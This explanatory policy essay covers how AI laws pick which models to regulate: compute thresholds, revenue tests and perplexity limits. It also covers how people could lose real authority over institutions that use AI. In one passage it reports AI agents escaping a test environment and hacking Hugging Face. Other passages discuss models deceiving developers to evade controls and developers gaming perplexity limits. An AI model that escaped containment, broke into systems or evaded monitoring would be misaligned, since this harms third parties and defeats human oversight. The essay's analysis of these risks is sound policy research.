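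A compute threshold has an advantage here over ordinary measures of company size, because it exempts most small companies but still covers a small company that trains a very large model. The Californian report points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may have fairly few employees, while a large company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. A threshold based on staff numbers could miss the three AI developers and catch the larger company.

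Lawmakers also copied from one another. The executive order, SB 1047 and SB 53 all set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster repeats the order's figures for network speed (100 gigabits per second) and capacity (10²⁰ operations per second). The committee says SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the EU act and the experts' report, and notes that its compute threshold matches SB 1047's.

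The same analysis describes 10²⁶ as operations *per second*, which confuses the total work with the speed of a machine. A computer that fast could finish a training run at the threshold in one second. This may be only a slip, but someone taking the figure from an earlier text is more likely to make it than someone who has just worked out why the figure should be there.

Copying another law's threshold can make sense, since companies would rather face one definition than several. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider similar thresholds elsewhere and to align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose. But copying can't explain the executive order's threshold, which came first, or why the EU chose a number ten times lower.

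Lawmakers may have first chosen compute partly because they were in a hurry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the EU "scrambled" to change its AI Act to cover generative models. A single number that experts could calculate was attractive in those circumstances for several reasons.

### Rules that use something else

Recent federal bills rely less on compute alone. In July 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal oversight of advanced AI. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's first tier used the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while a further tier combined thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months.

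This trigger can also work early, because a company's past spending is known before it trains its next model. But the sponsors gave a different reason for it. Congressman Obernolte's office said in a statement that tying coverage to large investments in AI research would let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary federal red tape.

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when and how the government would step in:

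| Bill | Main check | Who evaluates the models? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Tests before internal or external deployment, against government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

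Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act's main check comes at a model's release, when the developer has test results. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, before a company's own staff start using a model, but still after the model exists and can be tested. Either act could use training compute to decide which models need a check, and no one would have to know the amount before training.

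An older Senate proposal, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Developers can know their compute before training, but the testing happens months later, so the case for using compute in this bill has to rest on compute's other advantages.

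Early knowledge of inputs could matter a great deal for one power in the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would let CAISI, a federal AI testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop models. If CAISI limited training compute, a company would have to plan each run to stay within the limit. The law would then restrict compute itself, and might also use it to decide which companies are covered. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

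### Motive or later justification?

The evidence that lawmakers chose compute because it is known in advance is strongest for the executive order and SB 1047. Both were meant to reach companies before training, so a trigger based on test results or harm would have come too late. This evidence is indirect, because neither text explains the choice of compute. It also fits a broader motive, since lawmakers could have used a planned budget in the same way.

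The record suggests that EU lawmakers chose compute because it roughly tracks capabilities, and used the fact that companies know their compute in advance only to justify an early deadline for notice. Both reasons matter, because useful early notice requires a measure that companies know in advance and that relates to capabilities.

For SB 53, advance knowledge looks more like a later justification than the original reason for choosing compute. Lawmakers kept the compute threshold from earlier texts, then adopted the experts' reasons as a guide to replacing it. Those reasons will still influence which measure California uses next.

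We can compare the motives by asking what would have happened if compute had lacked one of its advantages. If developers could calculate compute only at the end of training, SB 1047 would have needed a different trigger for its first set of duties. The EU would have lost its earliest notices but could have kept most of its other duties. SB 53 could have worked almost unchanged. If the threshold had covered hundreds of startups, California's lawmakers would probably have changed it or added an exemption. They added an exemption even though only companies able to spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run were likely to reach the threshold.

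## What happens when training compute stops tracking capability?

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and chief architect of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported the post in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

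California's SB 53 defines a model as a "frontier model" only if its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, and New York uses the same threshold. A model trained with less compute can therefore be among the most capable in the world without legally being a frontier model. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for such a model, however large the company that releases it.

McCandlish gave no figures for particular models, and he said only that "most" are below California's threshold, so some may be above it. If Anthropic has trained even one such model, it is still a frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may also cover many of the models that fall below California's.

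His disclosure could mean that the threshold is too high, which lawmakers can correct by lowering it. A worse possibility is that some models trained with less compute are now more capable than others trained with more, which lawmakers can't fix by choosing a different threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

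The obstacle could have been the compute threshold, the definition of harm, or both. The law's wording suggests that the definition alone was enough.

The kind of conduct was not the problem. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists what a model has to do for a risk to count as catastrophic. The list includes carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evading the control of the developer or user. But the risk must also be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 requires a report in four situations:

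- Someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

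Press accounts describe a break-in at one company, with no deaths and no losses near a billion dollars, which rules out the first three situations. The fourth is the closest match, but escaping from a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and the state would also have had to see a greater risk of catastrophe.

All four situations also require a frontier model, so the incident could have fallen outside them for a second reason if the models were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI doesn't usually publish its training compute. Either way, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would not have made the incident reportable, but a broader definition of harm might have. The incident is weak evidence against compute thresholds, but good evidence that a law can cover the right company without covering what its models do.

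Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill defined incidents more broadly and did not always require an injury. But its compute and cost conditions could also have excluded the models.

In November 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by state officials and outside experts that addresses both obstacles. According to the governor's office's summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", more incident reporting, and independent tests during training, development and deployment. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, adds that state officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain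 a system that had gone wrong.

If lawmakers apply the baseline standards literally to all companies, training compute will no longer determine who has to meet them. But these are recommendations, and lawmakers would have to decide whether small developers should face the same standards as OpenAI.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. They improve the model's design, select better data, or divide compute more efficiently between the size of the model and the amount of data. If these improvements reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, then after three years the requirement is 27 times smaller:

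10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP

President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ in October 2023. At this rate, a developer in October 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with that much compute while using little more than a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The true rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at roughly two- to sixfold a year. This range makes a large difference to how long a threshold lasts:

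| Annual fall in the compute requirement | Equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5×10²⁵ | 2.5×10²⁵ | 1.3×10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3×10²⁵ | 1.1×10²⁵ | 3.7×10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7×10²⁵ | 2.8×10²⁴ | 4.6×10²³ | 1.3 years |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the threefold rate to calculate that if a training run needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022, achieving the same result in 2024 would have taken only about 1,000. Inspectors who want to detect training runs that reach a given level of ability therefore have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

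In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate in a different way. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale, using this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so on a benchmark with α = 1, a year of progress would raise a score from 50% to about 63%. The researchers' estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

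*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions what such rates mean, including an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year, which halves the compute needed for the same performance every eight months. It finds that some improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Two of these may account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: replacing an older type of neural network with transformers, and discovering that developers should train on more data relative to a model's size. Companies gained more from both as they increased their compute, even without inventing anything new.

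If this is right, time alone doesn't make every training run more efficient. A small developer training far below the threshold may gain much less than the table suggests, so dangerous abilities may take longer to reach models trained with little compute. The finding is less reassuring about large companies, which train models at the scale where the efficiency gains are greatest.

More recent data suggest that progress has accelerated. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

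These figures reflect both greater compute and better methods, so they can't replace the estimates in the table. But a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. McCandlish's disclosure fits this view.

### Gains that a count of training compute misses

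Post-training has also weakened the link between compute and capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The laws do count the compute used for this, but the amount is a poor guide to how much ability it adds, because a developer with better practice problems or a better scoring program can get more capability from the same number of operations.

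Some capability gains come from computation done when a model answers, which training thresholds don't count. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, were early examples of models that work through a problem at length before answering, and they seem to do better with more time. A model with 300 billion active parameters uses about 6×10¹¹ operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes 3×10¹⁴ operations, while one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 3×10¹⁶. The second answer uses 100 times as much compute and may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same. Users decide after release how much of this computation to pay for, so a developer can't know the amount in advance.

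Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that o1 had made SB 1047 outdated before it could become law, because o1-preview and o1-mini probably would not have met the bill's definition of a covered model.

Training a small model on a large model's outputs, known as distillation, has a similar effect, because the EU's guidelines don't count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. Hyperdimensional noted that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4, which it put at 1.8 trillion parameters, on key benchmarks. Distillation is one possible reason, along with better data and longer training.

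These gains can make training compute rank models in the wrong order, as well as leave a threshold in the wrong place. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. On the capability scale built by Ho and colleagues, who include Epoch researchers, GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its high setting and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. GPT-5's lead equals about a year of progress at the frontier. A threshold set between the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5.

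Compute can still distinguish models when the gap between them is large. A model trained with 10²² FLOP is very unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁵. But regulators are most interested in models near the frontier, where compute may differ by less than a factor of ten and differences in method can easily matter more than differences in compute.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made a broad case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, which her company summarised in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). She argued mainly that compute does not determine capability and that capability does not determine risk.

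The summary gives examples of small models that outperformed much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Removing duplicates from the training data or choosing the data more carefully can also improve a model without more compute. In some studies, performance fell as training compute rose.

The summary's discussion of risk emphasises the contents of the training data, the safety work on the model and the setting in which people use it. It compares compute thresholds with the thresholds doctors use for low birth weight and aviation authorities use for collision risk. Unlike compute thresholds, those rest on a clear and well-documented relationship between the measure and the harm.

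The summary also warned that developers might manipulate their compute totals, and that regulators might neglect present harms because no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds. The claim about existing models soon became outdated, and in 2025 Kumar and Manning counted models above both thresholds.

Supporters of thresholds can accept much of this. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a filter for choosing which models to examine, so it doesn't have to rank every model correctly. It doesn't matter to them if an 8-billion-parameter model beats an old 180-billion-parameter one, provided neither is dangerous. The filter works as long as few dangerous models fall below the threshold, and lawmakers can adjust the threshold as methods improve. Cohere's own suggestions include thresholds that change over time.

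It is harder to say whether the threshold should rise or fall. Hyperdimensional pointed out that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies, which is a reason to raise it. But as training gets more efficient, a given ability will appear in smaller runs, which is a reason to lower it. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. Over three years, a threshold meant to follow those runs would rise from 10²⁶ to 1.25×10²⁸ FLOP, while one meant to follow a fixed ability would fall to 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP, leaving the two more than 3,000 times apart.

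Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. If they want early warning of abilities that no model has yet had, the threshold should keep pace with the most advanced models. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a weapon, it has to keep falling for as long as that ability remains dangerous. SB 53 uses one number for both purposes.

Thresholds are also slow to change. The EU act lets the Commission change its threshold as technology develops, but in California only the legislature can. If a change takes 18 months and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, reaching that capability will take about a fifth as much compute by the time the new threshold takes effect.

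The reply to Hooker was stronger in 2024 than it is now. It relied on new dangers appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. If some of the most capable models are below the threshold, as McCandlish's statement implies, the threshold can miss a new danger where it first appears. Lowering it would probably bring many of these models back under the law, but a regulator would then have to keep lowering it without knowing how much compute the next frontier model will need.

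### Lower lines and rules for companies

Proposals to repair the threshold differ in how early a developer would know the result:

| Trigger or limit | When is it known? | What does it catch that a 10²⁶ line misses? | What can it still miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line at 10²⁵ FLOP | As an estimate before training | Efficient frontier models, for a few years | Later models that need even less compute |
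| A company's revenue or spending | From last year's accounts, before it plans a model | All models from a large company | New and small companies |
| Perplexity | As a forecast before training, then as a measurement during pre-training | Gains from better data and pre-training methods | Gains from post-training and from computation during use |
| A capability score after post-training | As a measurement late in training | Gains from every stage of training | Abilities that the tests don't cover |

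Lowering the threshold is the simplest change and keeps all the timing advantages of using compute. If improvement is threefold a year, moving from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset about two years of it. The lower threshold would also cover many more models, judging by Kumar and Manning's count.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall from Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million in 2024 to roughly $4 million in 2026, which many startups could afford. Each time lawmakers lower the compute threshold, it spares fewer small companies, and sparing them was California's best-documented reason for having a threshold.

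A revenue or spending test can protect small companies directly, and last year's accounts are available even earlier than a compute estimate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that deciding which companies the rules should cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

SB 53 already has a revenue test, but it applies on top of the compute test. A company with $10 billion in revenue would have no duties under the law if it had never started a training run above 10²⁶ operations. To close this gap, lawmakers would have to make revenue an alternative to compute, so that meeting either test is enough, or drop the compute test for large companies.

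Another advantage of rules for companies is that developers can't avoid them by changing how they train. Hyperdimensional warned that if cloud providers had to identify only customers above a certain amount of compute, evaders would learn from the rule how small to make each piece of a training run. Splitting a run among several data centres makes it harder for any one provider to see, but doesn't reduce the company's total spending. Hyperdimensional also thought compute thresholds were a reasonable way to describe the models that the four largest AI companies would train over the next couple of years. If those companies are the target, a law can identify them by their size.

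This approach weakens as abilities get cheaper. If training methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the cost of a given ability falls almost fourfold a year. An ability that took a $70 million run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would cost about $1.2 million three years later. A company with little revenue could then train a model that only the largest companies could afford in 2024. Company rules therefore reach the first developers of a dangerous ability much better than they reach later ones.

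A company's revenue also doesn't show which of its models needs attention. A regulator would need other facts about the company's work, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute among different uses. The last would reveal compute that a count for one model leaves out, such as the compute used for the experiments behind it.

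### Limits on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure closer to capability than training compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely ones. Perplexity is measured after pre-training, on text the model has not seen. Better data and methods reduce perplexity even if compute stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would not become outdated as pre-training gets more efficient.

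Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, which is a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what those abilities will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

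Developers could apply such a limit early, because they can forecast loss from small training runs, then track it throughout pre-training and stop when it reaches the limit. By tracking compute, they would learn only that they had used the planned number of operations. But there might be little time to react. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, models would cross the whole range from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with about 11 months at the earlier rate of 0.022.

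Perplexity is harder than compute for outsiders to check, because a cloud provider can count a customer's chips but can't see the model's loss. It is also hard to compare across companies, which divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might give a sentence the same probability, with a total loss of 12, but divide it into 10 and 15 tokens. Their average losses per token would be 1.2 and 0.8, and their perplexities would be 3.3 and 2.2. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a shared limit than they were. Measuring loss per character on a common set of texts would remove most of this problem.

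Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

Kaplan first objects that pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. Ranking models by training compute produces the same kind of error.

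He also warned that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without making the model less capable. By contrast, a developer that wants a lower compute figure generally has to give something up.

Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on loss could slow the growth of capability but make each gain more dangerous.

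The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already examined a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that this version would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI development.

In their simple example of cheating, a developer builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and because −ln(0) is infinite, its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite too. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but subtler ones would be harder to find. A company could also have honest reasons to change its tokens or train for something other than predicting the next one, and it might not be clear whether that counted as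 cheating.

Their other main worry is that companies would keep improving their methods while the limit was in force. If methods improved threefold during a one-year limit, a company could end the year getting results from the same chips that would previously have taken three times as much compute. Capabilities could jump when the limit ended, or when someone broke it. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay would still be worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighed the benefit of the extra time. They would prefer to limit research on pre-training methods as well.

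Some evidence on how much a perplexity limit would slow progress comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's study of reasoning models with published weights. Among models with the same perplexity before post-training, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behaved the same way, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to them, especially since a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into post-training.

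Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone might turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could later add limits on post-training to the standard.

Kaplan's alternative is to track pre-training loss together with the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A measure of general capability would have put o3 above GPT-4.5. But developers can't measure general capability reliably until much of the post-training is done. By then they have spent most of the money and have a model that could escape or be stolen. Loss can be measured earlier and could still serve as a signal to strengthen security or start testing, even if it isn't accurate enough to be the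 only limit.

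## What would show people losing control of institutions, and when?

Limits on training compute and perplexity apply to AI models, but people could lose control of the institutions that use those models even if every model works as its developer intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. AI could remove that need gradually, without any single failure that would prompt a government to act.

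People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them. A government that needs soldiers, taxpayers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing, even if it holds no elections. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

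### How people could lose influence

Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP and pay for labour at about 60%. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, less income will go to workers, and companies will have less reason to serve them. Managers may want people to keep making the important decisions, but a company that waits for human approval could lose business to one that doesn't. In the milder version, people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe version, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and many people struggle to afford necessities.

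States depend on people for taxes, security and administration. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources, so they need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position. It could also use AI to replace police officers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Elections might continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring voters.

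The argument about culture, which here includes beliefs and customs as well as art and media, is that ideas have always needed people to spread them. An idea that ruined the communities that held it therefore tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without that limit.

Trouble in one area can also spread to the others, since companies lobby governments and governments influence the media. Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money could make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then rely on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on taxes on their wages.

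### Criticism and later work

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will progress unhindered, although society shapes how technology develops. Courts, unions, voters and cautious managers could slow the process. If they can, the outcome is less likely, but measurement is more useful, because they could act on a warning.

Another common reply is that one part of society would correct another, as when a state regulates its economy. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* answers that each such correction is reasonable by itself, but all the parts would come to rely less on people at the same time. The state would then have to do more to protect people just as it needed them less.

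*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the objection that matters most for measurement, which is that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people now. Kulveit and colleagues call today's institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want, but concede that there is often no outside reference point for measuring this. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether people have lost influence or never had it.

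Later papers extend the argument. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes short-sighted policy as a cause. Governments deal with visible emergencies and neglect slow changes, so over about thirty years democracy could keep its form but lose its substance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models now, and suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't reflect human values. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small decreases in control until they have given up authority.

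### Formal and real authority

Human control of an institution is people's ability to change what it does when they want to. People can have this ability without using it, so an institution that nobody interferes with may still be under control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset goals. It adds that people can lose this capacity through many small delegations, each of which may be sensible.

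People can have the right to change an institution without being able to do so. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A company's shareholders, for example, have formal authority over its board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

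In their model, a manager and a subordinate look for a project. The manager has a probability E of finding out which project is best for her, and that project is worth B. The subordinate has a probability e of finding the project he prefers, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests match. If the manager knows enough, she chooses for herself. Otherwise, she approves the subordinate's proposal, if he has one. Before the cost of her own research, she can expect:

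EB + (1 − E)eαB

The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and his superior is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 20% and e is 90%, he effectively decides 72% of the time, although she could legally overrule him every time.

The model also shows why a sensible manager might stop checking work as the system doing it improves. If she learns the facts, she gets B instead of an average of eαB, a gain of (1 − eα)B. With a subordinate for whom e is 0.6 and α is 0.8, she gains 0.52B. If an AI system raises these numbers to 0.98 and 0.95, she gains only about 0.07B, so it makes sense for her to spend much less effort on checking.

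Managers also check less when they have too much to do. If a manager supervises twice as many subordinates with the same total effort, she can give each half as much attention. In Aghion and Tirole's model, her total effort actually falls, because subordinates with more freedom do more research of their own and she gains less from checking them. Urgent decisions have a similar effect because they leave her less time to investigate.

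The manager in Aghion and Tirole's model could start checking again whenever it became worthwhile, but real staff might no longer know how. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who supervise AI agents may eventually lose the skills needed to do so. It calls the wider problem "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster than people can review, and notes that this can begin long before anything visibly fails.

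*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which people keep formal authority but lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. It calls disempowerment permanent only in that case. An institution that could rebuild its staff in three years has lost some control but still has a realistic way to regain it.

### When each measure becomes known

Kulveit and colleagues propose many measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount these systems spend without supervision, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. These measures would become available at very different times. Researchers can measure a law's complexity while it is still a draft, but they can count AI systems' decisions only after the systems start making them.

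The following measures are sorted from the earliest to the latest:

| Measure | When is it known? | What does it show? | How can it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers delegated by law or contract | Usually before the handover | Who has the right to decide, change the system or end its use | People may be unable to use their rights |
| Planned budget | Usually before the financial year | The most time staff will have for reviews | Spending may not follow the plan |
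| How often people overrule the system | Within days or weeks | How often people change the result | The rate falls when the system improves and when people stop checking |
| Time spent on each review | Within days or weeks | Whether people had time to think | A slow reviewer may still defer to the system |
| Share of planted errors caught | After each test | Whether people notice mistakes | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
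| Who can stop the system, and how fast | After each exercise | Whether people can run the institution without it | A short exercise is easier than a long interruption |
| Labour's share of income | About eight weeks after each quarter in the US | How much of the economy's income goes to workers | It changes for many other reasons |
| Match between public opinion and policy | After several years, or more than a decade | Whether governments do what the public wants | Governments and voters may agree by coincidence |

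The early measures mostly concern formal authority. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. An agency can settle all of this before it uses the system. A budget is better evidence of real authority, because it limits how much checking anyone can do. If a ministry plans to cut its reviewers by 90%, outsiders can work out in advance how little time will remain for each case.

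Once a system is in use, the simplest measure is how often people overrule it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing its work. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high rate isn't necessarily good either, so it recommends also examining individual cases and asking whether reviewers have the time and the power to refuse.

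Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority in companies by counting overruled proposals, but they note that the count is biased because subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be refused. Refusals can therefore be rare because the manager is firmly in charge. An AI system trained on its reviewers' past decisions might produce the same effect. Managers may also deliberately let minor matters pass and step in only on important ones, so it would help to count important cases separately.

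The measure also depends on which cases people see. *Beyond accuracy* points out that good reviewers can't correct results that never reach them. If a system sends people only its low-confidence cases, they may overrule many of those and never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

An agency can get around some of these problems by planting cases with known mistakes in reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends doing this regularly and testing whether reviewers can do the task unaided. It also suggests recording each reviewer's judgement before showing the machine's answer, and practising how to halt the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should give reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree, and that auditors should check a sample of the agreements.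 These methods take staff time, which most organisations hope to save by using AI.

Complaints from the public are further evidence, but a low number is hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not know how to appeal, or may fear the consequences. It recommends checking how long appeals take, how many succeed and whether a different person re-examines the case.

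### Labour's share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing goods and services. This year is on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

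This statistic comes out fairly promptly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) came out on 25 November, 56 days after the quarter ended, and included the quarter's first figure for gross domestic income. The government assembles the data from records that employers and companies already keep. But the number can lag behind changes in who makes decisions, because a company may hand decisions to an AI system long before it cuts its payroll, or without ever cutting it.

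Labour's share of income also doesn't measure control. It can fall while workers earn more, if other income grows faster. For example, if pay and other income each start at $50 billion, and pay grows by 4% while other income grows by 8%, pay rises to $52 billion but its share falls from 50% to about 49.1%. Much of the other income also goes to people, as shareholders, landlords or business owners, and they may control companies more directly than employees do. Pay could also stay high where workers have little control, such as in an agency whose staff approve everything a computer recommends.

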